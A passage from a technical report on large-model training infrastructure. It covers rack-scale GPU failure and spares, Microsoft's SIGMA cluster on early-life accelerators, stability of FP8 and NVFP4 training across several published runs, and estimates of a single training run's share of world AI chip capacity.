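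Outside estimates from late 2025 went further and treated this memory as a limit on the size of the most widely used models. They assumed that the largest of these models already had several trillion parameters and needed domains with at least several terabytes of memory. On this view, Google's pods would be better suited to models with tens of trillions of parameters, because even 256 TPU v7 chips have about 50 terabytes. Nvidia's customers would have to wait for larger racks, which might not be common before 2028 or 2029.

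These estimates are guesses, because developers keep the sizes of their models secret, and the limit is less strict than the estimates suggest. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has described serving its V3 model from groups of 320 GPUs in 40 eight-chip servers. A small domain therefore does not rule out a large model, though it can make the model slower or more expensive to serve.

### When part of a rack fails

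The size of the rack matters most after a failure. A faulty GPU usually takes its tray of four out of service, but a coolant leak or power fault can disable all 72 GPUs in the rack. Operators then need a spare rack to replace it, whereas in a cluster of eight-chip servers they can replace a failed server with a single spare server.

Operators can prepare for smaller faults by leaving one or two trays in every rack idle. Suppose each tray works 99% of the time and the trays fail independently:

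| Trays the job uses | GPUs idle in a healthy rack | Chance that a rack has enough working trays | Racks short of trays, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0% | 83.5% | 165 |
| 17 | 5.6% | 98.6% | 14 |
| 16 | 11.1% | 99.9% | fewer than 1 |

Two spare trays per rack nearly eliminate the problem, but they leave one GPU in nine idle. Lablup's 504-GPU cluster of eight-chip servers kept under 5% in reserve. It could use a spare server anywhere in the cluster, whereas a spare tray can join only its own rack's NVLink network. Spares also affect model design. With 16 trays in use, a job has 64 chips per rack, and 144 experts no longer divide evenly among them, so a developer might choose 128.

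All the chips in a rack depend on its NVLink switches and cables, and Nvidia redesigned both for Rubin after two versions of the rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports the company's claims that a rack can keep running while someone removes a switch tray, and that trays without cables make assembly and servicing 18 times faster. These are a vendor's statements about a new product, not measurements from a training run.

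Assembly can introduce faults as well. ASUS tests each Rubin rack before delivery, first tray by tray and then as a whole, and runs it under power to monitor its temperature and power supply. NVIDIA calls on-site installation "error-prone" and plans to have partners deliver racks in containers, with the cables and pipes already connected and tested. It claims this will cut installation at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days, and expects the first deliveries in early 2027.

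### Microsoft's experience with a new accelerator

*SIGMA* (2025), a paper by a team at Microsoft Research, describes training on immature hardware in detail. From March 2025 the team ran a cluster that grew to 2,144 "early-life" accelerators, meaning chips that had only recently come into use. The paper does not say who made them.

At first the cluster had 5.5 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 accelerators. That is about one every 290 chip-days, or about seven times the per-chip rate of unexpected interruptions in Llama 3 405B's training run. Jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators had a median of 2.7 hours between failures. Many failed within 5 to 20 minutes, while still loading data or a checkpoint, which suggested that some machines had been faulty before the job began.

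Diagnosis was slow because the failures were unfamiliar. Some produced no clear error code, and others made the job hang silently, sometimes for more than 30 minutes before a communication timeout ended it. Alarms the team designed for older platforms often missed the new faults. In March a job took two and a half hours on average to resume after a failure, and a faulty machine took 116 hours to return to service.

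The team responded by testing every machine before assigning it to a job. It also wrote software that compares each machine with the others in its job, as Amazon's does, and with its own past behaviour. For unknown faults, a language model proposes a cause, writes code to check the measurements and tries again if the evidence is unclear. The system then isolates the suspect machine and checks whether the job recovers. Once the team understands a fault, the software turns it into a rule that catches the next case immediately.

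| 2025 | March | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest large job before a failure (hours) | 24 | 37 | 26 | 56 | 80 |
| Average time to resume a job (minutes) | 151 | 22 | 45 | 7 | 10 |
| Hardware failures the system handled by itself | 43% | 88% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Share of the cluster's time in effective use | 12% | 85% | 86% | 95% | 94% |

The last row makes the improvement look larger than it was. Machines were available 86% of the time even in March, but jobs seem to have occupied only 13% of the cluster's time, so most of the jump in April came from using the machines more. The shorter recovery times are better evidence of improvement. By July, a faulty machine was also back in service after 12 hours.

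The first row shows only the best job of each month. If failures came at a constant rate, a month whose longest job ran 80 hours would be consistent with an average of very roughly 20 hours between failures. At Meta's Llama 3 failure rate, 2,048 chips would average 25 hours between failures, so by July the new accelerators may have been almost as reliable as Meta's H100s.

The new platform also produced arithmetic errors. The vendor's version of one attention routine computed wrong gradients, and a matrix library gave different results for identical blocks of numbers. To find such errors before a run, the team put the same data and weights through each part of the model on the new platform and on an established one. It then ran ten optimiser steps and compared the results by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two sets of numbers point in the same direction. The team treated any score below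 0.99 as abnormal, and the attention parameters scored 0.16. Some other differences were harmless and arose because the two platforms generated random numbers differently.

Only one of the three learning failures that *SIGMA* describes in detail came from the new platform:

| Cause | Time to diagnose | Training time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic bug in the attention routine | 4 days | 0.03 days |
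| Poor choice of active experts and weight decay | 11 days | 0.4 days |
| Poor starting values for some of the parameters | 14 days | 15 days |

The other two came from the design of the model and its training, and would presumably have occurred on any chip. New hardware still made them harder to solve, because the team first had to work out whether the hardware or the design was causing them.

To catch a bad design earlier, the researchers compared a model that had collapsed with several healthy ones. In the healthy models, the expert parameters were generally larger in later layers. In the collapsed model, those in the middle layers were much smaller than those at either end. The researchers used this pattern to detect a problem in the main run at step 6,000, whereas the loss in a comparable run had not collapsed until step 30,000. They fixed the problem by changing the part of the loss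 that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. Checking for the pattern takes little effort, but it was found in only a few models and may not hold for others.

The main run trained a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, on 2,048 accelerators. This was its only learning failure in 75 days. Utilisation rose from 10% to 21% over twelve weeks of tuning. Llama 3 405B reached 41%, but mixture-of-experts models usually have lower utilisation. Removing one of the model's 64 layers to balance the pipeline, much as Meta had done, accounted for part of the gain. Two ordinary software problems had also made some machines fall behind: leftover files in memory, and pauses at different times to clear unused data. Fixing both raised average throughput from 85% to 98% of the run's best speed.

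### Is a new generation less stable at first?

Microsoft's record is good evidence that it can be. Meta's data also support this, since faulty GPU computation was much rarer in the later job on 32,000 GPUs than in Llama 3's training.

Lablup's cluster is the best counterexample, because its failure rate was not clearly higher than Meta's with H100s even though its B200s were then a new generation. The B200 could run software that Nvidia had developed over many earlier generations, while Microsoft's accelerator may have had much newer tools. If so, a new vendor or software platform is a greater risk than a new chip from an established vendor.

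Lablup's result is weak evidence about the rack, however, because eight-chip servers lack the rack's long NVLink cables, separate switch trays and shared cooling. These parts were new with the GB200, and a developer moving from H100 servers had to learn to operate them as well as the chips.

Time probably explains only part of the improvement at Microsoft. The team also screened out bad machines and automated its repairs, and *SIGMA* does not separate those effects from any change in the hardware. A new delivery of the same accelerators could therefore contain as many weak machines as the first. Its operators would have better tests to find them only if the first operators had shared what they learned. Microsoft has released its software as open source.

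## Eight-bit and four-bit training over trillions of tokens, 2022 to 2026

Nvidia has made its chips faster partly by having them calculate with numbers that use fewer bits. The H100 introduced FP8 in 2022, and Blackwell added 4-bit formats, including Nvidia's own, NVFP4. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed. A GB200 does 10,000 trillion operations per second in NVFP4, twice its FP8 speed and four times its BF16 speed, and a GB300 reaches 15,000 trillion. Rubin is an exception, because its speed increases much more between 16 bits and 8.

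A number with half the bits takes half the memory and half the time to move, and it needs a smaller multiplication circuit. To multiply two mantissas, the chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving their length quarters the number of combinations. The adders and wiring shrink less, so the usual gain is about a factor of two.

In exchange, the format covers a narrower range of values in coarser steps. Developers have been cautious about adopting it because some of the resulting failures appear only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens.

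### Formats and shared scales

The name of a small format gives its layout. E4M3, for example, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, plus one bit for the sign.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Smallest number above zero | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 0.25 |
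| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Developers commonly use E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range. The 4-bit format can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

Few real values fit those sizes, so the software divides a group of numbers by a shared scale, rounds them, and multiplies by the scale after the calculation. It normally chooses the scale so that the largest number in the group equals the format's maximum after division. One unusually large number, called an outlier, therefore makes the rounding coarser for every number in the group.

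Suppose a tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's weights) has eight values, the largest of which is 24. With one scale for the whole tensor, the scale is 24 ÷ 6 = 4, so the smallest positive number that can be represented is 0.5 × 4 = 2. With a separate scale for each block of four values, the first block, whose largest value is 0.6, can use a scale of 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1.

| Block | Original number | One scale for the tensor | One scale per block |
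|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Block scaling preserves the values in the first block, but not those that share a block with the outlier. Rounding to 4 bits turns any number smaller than 1/24 of the largest in its group into zero. In the FP8 format E4M3, this happens only below about 1/460,000 of the largest, which is why FP8 can often use one scale per tensor and FP4 cannot.

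Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes two ways to store the scales. The older MX formats, such as MXFP8 and MXFP4, share one scale among 32 numbers, and the scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 shares one scale among 16 numbers and stores it in E4M3, with a further 32-bit scale for the whole tensor. In the example, MXFP4 would have to use a scale of 0.125 for the first block, which rounds 0.60 to 0.50. NVFP4 would use 0.098, which rounds 0.60 to 0.59. Including the block scales, an NVFP4 number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

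### An instability that took 200 billion tokens to appear

Earlier published tests of FP8 training had stopped at 100 billion tokens. In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on more tokens than that, using 256 Intel Gaudi2 accelerators. The FP8 loss matched the BF16 loss until about 200 billion tokens, then diverged.

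They traced the failure to SwiGLU, a function that many language models apply inside each layer. It multiplies the layer's input x by two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, and combines the results:

SwiGLU(x) = (x · w₁) × (x · w₂) × σ(x · w₂)

The last factor, σ, is the sigmoid function, which is close to 1 when x · w₂ is large. If w₁ and w₂ are also nearly the same, the output is close to the square of x · w₂, so an input ten times as large gives an output about a hundred times as large. Most other activation functions grow only in proportion to their input.

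At first, w₁ and w₂ were only weakly correlated. In the part of the model that later produced outliers, their correlation rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, while the weights grew. Occasional very large outputs followed. The software used delayed scaling, which sets each tensor's scale from its largest values in recent steps because measuring the current values first would take extra time. A sudden outlier therefore exceeded the range that the scale allowed.

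Fishman and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the weights must align, though it is weaker evidence than the measured alignment. Weight decay pulls both vectors towards zero, so once training has settled, the gradient of the loss has to balance that pull. For large inputs, this gives w₁ = Aw₂ and w₂ = Aw₁ for some symmetric matrix A. They conclude that w₁ must equal w₂ or −w₂, but this does not follow for every such matrix. If A leaves one direction unchanged and reverses another, two vectors at right angles can satisfy both equations.

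Keeping only SwiGLU's output in BF16 prevented the divergence, which supports the diagnosis because it shows that the other FP8 calculations were not enough to cause it. The proposed fix, Smooth-SwiGLU, scales each channel of the output separately before rounding and reverses the scaling after the next layer, so the model computes the same function apart from rounding.

| Llama 2 7B on Gaudi2 | Speed compared with BF16 | Result |
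|---|---|---|
| FP8 throughout | 37% faster | Diverged |
| SwiGLU's output in BF16 | 27% faster | Converged |
| Smooth-SwiGLU | 34% faster | Converged |

The 2024 paper shows the Smooth-SwiGLU run for only about 300 billion tokens, although its abstract mentions 2 trillion. The conference version of *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2025) extends the training curve to about 1.8 trillion tokens. The curve stays close to the BF16 curve, and the finished model did about as well as the BF16 model on the language tests.

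The same run stored Adam's two running averages in FP8 and kept 16-bit copies of the weights, which together cut memory use by about 30%. The average of the gradients could use E4M3, but the estimate of their variance needed E5M2. Adam divides by the square root of that estimate, so its smallest values affect the updates most.

SwiGLU is probably not the only source of outliers. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that normalisation layers and gated functions related to SwiGLU also amplify them. Unlike Smooth-SwiGLU, *PowLU* (2026) replaces SwiGLU with a function that grows more slowly for large inputs.

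### DeepSeek-V3: 14.8 trillion tokens in FP8

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper on the hardware, no earlier open model of this size had used FP8 for training.

DeepSeek limited the damage from outliers by giving each group of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale. It also left several parts of the model in higher precision. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists these as the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers), the output layer, the normalisation, the attention calculation and the part that assigns tokens to experts.

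Hopper's matrix units caused another problem. Each entry in the output matrix is a sum of thousands of products, and in FP8 the units keep only about 14 bits of the running total. Any product smaller than about 1/16,000 of that total disappears, so rounding errors build up even if every input has a suitable scale.

DeepSeek worked around this by splitting the sum. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the matrix units add 128 products, then pass the partial total to the chip's general-purpose units, which apply the block scales and add the result to a 32-bit total. Moving the partial totals takes time, so *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* recommends that chip makers provide more precise totals and built-in support for block scales. Blackwell's matrix units can themselves apply the scales of the MX formats and NVFP4 and produce 32-bit totals.

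DeepSeek tested its method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, reports that the FP8 loss in these tests stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. Each test covered about a trillion tokens, a fifteenth of the final run. DeepSeek did not also train V3 in BF16, so the gap for the full run is unknown. The company reports that V3's training had no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks to an earlier checkpoint.

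A similar method worked for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Ant Group. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) compares the model's FP8 and BF16 losses over 900 billion tokens and finds an average difference of about 0.1% and a maximum of 0.25%. Ant Group used the same block sizes as DeepSeek, added software that monitors every layer for signs of numerical problems, and normalised the vectors used in attention so that outliers would not spread from layer to layer.

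### Kimi K2: limiting the attention scores

Attention can also become unstable without any help from small number formats. For each token, the model computes a vector called a query, and for each earlier token a vector called a key. The score for a pair of tokens is

score = (query · key) ÷ √d

where d is the length of the vectors. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores become very large, one token can take almost all the weight, and small changes in the parameters can then switch the model's attention abruptly.

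*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of training stability in low precision, describes earlier work in which small models trained at high learning rates had the same growth in attention scores as large models.

Moonshot AI ran into this problem while preparing Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025. The company used Muon, a newer optimiser than Adam. Muon helps a model learn more from each token but makes its attention scores more likely to grow. In a smaller trial model, the scores passed 1,000.

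The remedy is a clipping rule, applied separately to each attention head, a part of the layer with its own queries and keys. After each optimiser update, the software looks up the largest score S that the head produced in that step. If S is above a limit τ, which Moonshot set at 100, the software shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys:

γ = τ ÷ S

query weights ← √γ × query weights

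key weights ← √γ × key weights

A score is a product of a query and a key, so the two factors of √γ multiply to γ and bring the largest score back to the limit. For example, if S is 400, γ is 0.25 and both sets of weights shrink by half. Kimi K2's actual rule is slightly more complicated because its heads share some key weights, which the software has to leave unchanged.

Moonshot published the unsmoothed loss for every step, and the curve has no spikes. Clipping plausibly prevented them, since the scores grew in the trial model, but Moonshot did not repeat the full run without clipping to confirm this.

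This remedy is part of the optimiser and changes the weights between steps, so it would work the same way on any accelerator and in any number format. A more precise chip would not have stopped the scores from growing.

### Nvidia's recipe for four bits

Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The model combines ordinary attention with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Smaller versions diverged early in training when every matrix multiplication in their linear layers ran in 4 bits without other measures. The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* adds four measures to prevent this.

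**Sensitive layers stay in BF16.** The last layers need more range and precision than FP4 has. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the first two and last eight of 62 blocks stayed in BF16. These blocks held 16% of the linear layers. Embeddings, the output layer, normalisation and attention also kept their usual precision, and the gradient sums and the optimiser's copy of the weights stayed in 32 bits. A later test suggested that keeping only the last four blocks in BF16 would have been enough.

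**Weights are scaled in square blocks of 16 × 16** so that they have the same rounded values in the forward and backward passes. The backward pass transposes each weight matrix, which turns a block of 16 numbers in a row into a block of 16 in a column. With such blocks, the same weight can have a different scale and rounded value in each pass, and the gradients would then belong to a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

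**A Hadamard transform spreads outliers.** It replaces 16 numbers with 16 sums and differences of them, so one large number becomes several moderate ones. Applying it to both matrices in a multiplication leaves the result unchanged apart from rounding, because (AH)(HᵀB) = AB. Nvidia first flips some signs at random, in case the outliers form a pattern that the transform would concentrate. Nvidia uses the transform only when computing the weight gradients.

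**Gradients are rounded at random.** The next value after 4 in the four-bit format is 6, so ordinary rounding always turns 4.5 into 4. If many gradients are near 4.5, the errors all go in the same direction. Stochastic rounding turns 4.5 into 4 three-quarters of the time and into 6 otherwise, so the average is right. It did harm when used on weights and activations, because its individual errors are larger than those of ordinary rounding.

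Nvidia tested these measures by removing them one at a time after 3.4 trillion tokens. Each removal made the loss worse.

With the full recipe, the NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's until the learning rate began to fall at 8 trillion tokens. By the end of training, it was slightly more than 1.5% higher than the FP8 model's. Most test scores were nearly the same. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model's coding average was lower, at 56.7% compared with 59.5%, which Nvidia suspects is noise.

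Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of the run closed the gap in loss. Switching only the forward pass during that stretch, about 6% of the run's total computation, reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. Most of the extra loss in this model therefore came from rounding in the forward pass.

### Twenty trillion tokens in four bits

Nvidia used nearly the same recipe for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the training compute comes to 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of that for Llama 3 405B. Nvidia calls the run the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training it knows of.

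Training the whole model again in BF16 would have been too expensive, so Nvidia copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. On average, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies.

| Model | Tokens | Compared with | How much higher the NVFP4 loss was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion | BF16 | 1.5% |
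| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | FP8 | Slightly over 1.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion parameters | 20 trillion | BF16 copies, 74 billion tokens each | Under 0.4% |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others because each BF16 copy started from weights that had already trained in NVFP4, so the comparison would miss any lasting damage from the earlier tokens. The copy made at 16 trillion tokens ended with a gap of only 0.03%, but both versions were diverging by then.

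The run diverged twice. Near 8 trillion tokens the loss rose because the engineers, to speed up communication, had begun adding the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. This change was unrelated to the 4-bit arithmetic. Nemotron 3 Ultra predicts several tokens ahead, and each extra prediction counts for a twentieth as much as the main one. BF16 has only seven mantissa bits, so the extra predictions' small contributions mostly disappeared when the software added them to the larger gradient. The loss on the furthest prediction began to spike first. Nvidia returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored the FP32 sums, and the problem went away.

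The cause of the divergence near 16 trillion tokens is unknown. It continued after a switch to BF16, so 4-bit arithmetic was not needed to sustain it, but the first 15 trillion tokens of 4-bit training may still have contributed. Nvidia stopped the divergence by returning to the 15-trillion-token point and lowering the learning rate from there, and decided to end the run at 20 trillion tokens.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a smaller model in the same family, describes an experiment in switching from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but the test scores did not, so Nvidia kept the whole run in NVFP4.

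In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) exempted even fewer layers from four-bit training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers. Nvidia's earlier models had diverged without those exemptions. The new model repeatedly rescales its activations to a fixed length, which probably helps by keeping outliers small. The paper reports no matching BF16 run, so it is unclear how much NVFP4 raised the loss.

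### Attempts by others

The clearest failure outside the chip makers occurred while training Apertus, an open Swiss model. After about 8 trillion tokens, its developers switched the 8-billion-parameter version to FP8 with one scale per tensor. Training became 26% faster and the loss rose by only about 0.01. According to *Apertus* (2025), training looked stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the loss rose substantially and the team returned to the earlier format. The same group later found that moving the normalisation layers reduced outliers and made FP8 stable.

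*μnit Scaling* (2025) found that a standard 13-billion-parameter model did not converge properly in FP8, although smaller ones did. The paper's method keeps values near a suitable size from the start, so the software can use constant scales. A 13-billion-parameter model trained normally with this method.

Four-bit results are harder to check. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) copied the architecture, batch size and precision of Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter test, but used different text because Nvidia had not released the exact data mixture. It also stopped training after 189 billion tokens instead of a trillion.

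*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared Nvidia's recipe with a new one, Mosaic, by training two Nvidia models on a trillion tokens. With Mosaic, the 8-billion-parameter model's final loss was just under 1.2% above BF16's. This gap was 0.24 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's recipe, so the gap with Nvidia's recipe was about 1.4%, close to the company's own figure of 1.5%. For the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, Mosaic's gap was about 0.8%. The differences between recipes were larger than the variation among three repeated runs.

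Extending low precision to attention seems to raise training loss more. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) combined NVFP4 layers with 8-bit arithmetic for part of the attention calculation. In a single pair of runs, the training loss after 100 billion tokens was 2.361, compared with 2.310 in BF16, a gap of 2.2%.

### How much time the small formats save

Real runs speed up much less than the chips' peak speeds suggest.

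| Model or method | Format | Gain over 16-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B with Smooth-SwiGLU | FP8 | 34% |
| μnit Scaling, 1 to 13 billion parameters | FP8 | 25–33% |
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | FP8 | 26% |
| Ling-1T | FP8 | About 15% |
| Dory1.0-4B | NVFP4 | About 20% |

The matrix multiplications run faster, but attention, normalisation and communication mostly do not, and converting the numbers takes extra time. If NVFP4 made its part of the work four times as fast and conversion took no time, a 20% gain in overall training speed would mean that part had taken up only 22% of each step. Matrix multiplication takes up a larger share of each step in larger models, so they should gain more.

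A higher loss can cancel the benefit of faster training. In Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter test, MXFP4's loss ended about one percentage point behind NVFP4's, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to catch up. At that ratio of extra tokens to loss, a 20% speed-up is worthwhile only if it raises the loss by less than about 0.6%. Nemotron 3 Ultra's reported gap is below this threshold, and the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models' gaps are well above it, although finishing training in BF16 would remove most of the difference. The ratio comes from one model and probably varies with model size and training length.

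### How far short tests predict long runs

Academic tests of 4-bit training are usually small. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) used models with 70 to 370 million parameters and 52 to 212 billion tokens. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) used 60 billion tokens on one eight-chip server. Most of these runs used fewer tokens than it took for FP8 training to diverge in Fishman and colleagues' work, and all used far fewer than it took for Nemotron 3 Ultra to diverge.

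| Run | Format | When the trouble appeared | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | FP8 | After about 200 billion tokens | Outliers from SwiGLU |
| Apertus 8B | FP8 | About 300 billion tokens after the switch to FP8 | Probably activation outliers |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVFP4 | Near 8 trillion tokens | Gradient sums in BF16 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVFP4 | Near 16 trillion tokens | Unknown |

Short tests are good for ruling out methods that fail immediately, such as 4-bit arithmetic in every layer of an ordinary model. They also seem to give a fair idea of the loss gap. Nvidia's gap was about 1.5% after a trillion tokens with one model and only slightly larger after 10 trillion with another. The gap widens during the final fall in the learning rate, so a test has to include that stage. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model would have looked much better if its test had ended at 8 trillion tokens.

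Tests on small models are a less reliable way to choose the training recipe. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, neither the size of the Hadamard transform nor its random signs made a noticeable difference. In a model with 12 billion, using a transform over four numbers instead of 16 raised the loss, and so did leaving out the random signs.

It is unclear whether 4-bit training becomes easier or harder as models grow. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) repeated an earlier 4-bit method and found that the gap to BF16 grew with model size, while Nemotron 3 Ultra had a smaller gap than Nvidia's smaller models. Both results could be correct, since the methods differ and Nvidia leaves many sensitive layers in higher precision.

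Slow changes inside the model are the hardest for short tests to reproduce. SwiGLU's weights took more than 100 billion tokens to align, so separate 50-billion-token runs would not have revealed the alignment, however many there were. Developers can reproduce these changes better by testing a new format from a late checkpoint, as Nvidia did, because the model then already has the large activations that cause trouble. Even so, a test as short as Nvidia's, which lasted 74 billion tokens, would have missed the Apertus failure.

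Monitoring activations and expert load during a long run can give earlier warning of divergence than the loss does. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, activations in the early layers began to grow abnormally at about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at around 11 trillion, which was 5 trillion tokens before the second divergence. Work also became concentrated on fewer experts over the same period. By 12 trillion tokens, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received about 12 times an even share, up from 4.8 times at the start. Nvidia found these patterns when it looked for the cause afterwards, and could not establish that either was responsible. The smaller Nemotron models did not develop the same early-layer spikes, so the engineers could not have learned to watch for them by testing those models.

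## One training run's share of world AI compute, 2020 to 2025

The largest training runs have grown enormously since 2020, and so has the world's supply of AI chips. Two fractions compare them:

capacity share = H100e assigned to the run ÷ H100e operating in the world at the time

annual share = H100e-hours the run used ÷ H100e-hours the world's chips could supply that year

An H100e-hour is one H100-equivalent running for one hour. The supply counts every hour of the year for every operating chip, whether the chip is busy or idle.

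A training run's share of the world's AI chips can be much larger than its share of a year's AI compute, because most runs last only a few months. If a run uses 3% of the world's chips for 90 days and the number of chips stays constant, its share of the year's compute is 3% × 90 ÷ 365, or 0.74%.

### Counting the world's chips

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so the total has to be estimated. Epoch AI publishes a table of quarterly sales that starts in 2022. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the company's AI computing revenue among chip models, then divides each part by an estimated price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the Google figures come from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, and the Huawei figures come from outside analysts.

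Nvidia said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Nvidia's numbers instead would raise the world total by about 5%.

The Amazon figures in the sales table need a correction. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. The totals below use the lower number, which removes about 740,000 H100e, or 4% of the table's total.

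The best source for chips sold before 2022 is an older Epoch AI series that covers only Nvidia and measures 16-bit speed. In that series, the Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2021 have a combined speed of 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 430,000 H100s. Adding later sales from the table gives the total delivered.

The table below assumes that delivered chips come into use one to two quarters after the sale. The main figure is the midpoint of the range, which reflects only the uncertainty in this delay.

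| Year | Operating at year-end (million H100e) | Average over the year (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.12 (0.11–0.14) | 0.08 (0.07–0.09) |
| 2021 | 0.31 (0.28–0.34) | 0.21 (0.18–0.23) |
| 2022 | 0.58 (0.55–0.62) | 0.45 (0.41–0.48) |
| 2023 | 1.3 (1.1–1.5) | 0.83 (0.74–0.91) |
| 2024 | 4.6 (4.0–5.3) | 2.6 (2.2–3.1) |
| 2025 | 14.5 (12.7–16.4) | 8.9 (7.6–10.1) |

These totals were calculated for this report from Epoch AI's data and are broadly consistent with the institute's own figures. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all chips delivered since 2022 at more than 15 million H100e, and the institute has since given a figure of about 20 million.

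The estimates for the early years are much less certain than those for the later ones. For 2022, the older series adds about 530,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, while the sales table adds only about 270,000. For Nvidia chips operating at the end of 2024, the two totals are almost the same, at about 3.9 million H100e each. The older series relies on a database covering only about a fifth of Nvidia's chips to estimate which ones the company was selling, so its early figures could easily be too high.

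By contrast, gaps in the chip data make the early shares too large. The data leave out Google's TPUs before the last quarter of 2022, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei before 2024, so they understate the early stock. Google accounted for 21% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2023. If it had held the same share of the world's chips in 2020, a run's true share that year would be about a fifth lower than the Nvidia series implies.

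Chips from smaller designers are missing throughout, but Epoch AI thinks these add up to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

The sales table also includes chips that have since been retired. Estimates of GPU lifespan range from about three years to more than nine, but the stock has grown so fast that the difference hardly affects recent totals. Even if every chip sold before 2022 had been scrapped, the stock at the end of 2025 would be only 3% smaller.

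### One calculation in full

Llama 3 405B has the best-documented inputs of any run here. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s, mainly in the spring of 2024.

In mid-May 2024, the operating stock was 2.4 million H100e if chips took one quarter to start work, or 1.7 million if they took two. The midpoint is 2.1 million, so

capacity share = 16,384 ÷ 2,100,000 = 0.8%

For the annual share, the training compute was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each chip did about 400 trillion useful operations per second. That comes to 26.4 million H100-hours. Meta reported effective training time above 90%, so interruptions could have raised the total to about 29 million, and 28 million is a reasonable middle figure. The average stock in 2024 was 2.64 million H100e, and the year had 8,784 hours:

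annual share = 28 million ÷ (2.64 million × 8,784) = 0.12%

In other words, the run used about one eight-hundredth of the computing that the world's AI chips could have done that year.

### Five runs compared

The other four runs need more guesswork because their developers disclosed less.

OpenAI has not published the hardware details of GPT-3's training run. The usual estimate is 10,000 V100s for about 15 days, which would mean 20% utilisation, a believable figure for an early run. At that time, the stock of Nvidia chips was equivalent to about 530,000 V100s.

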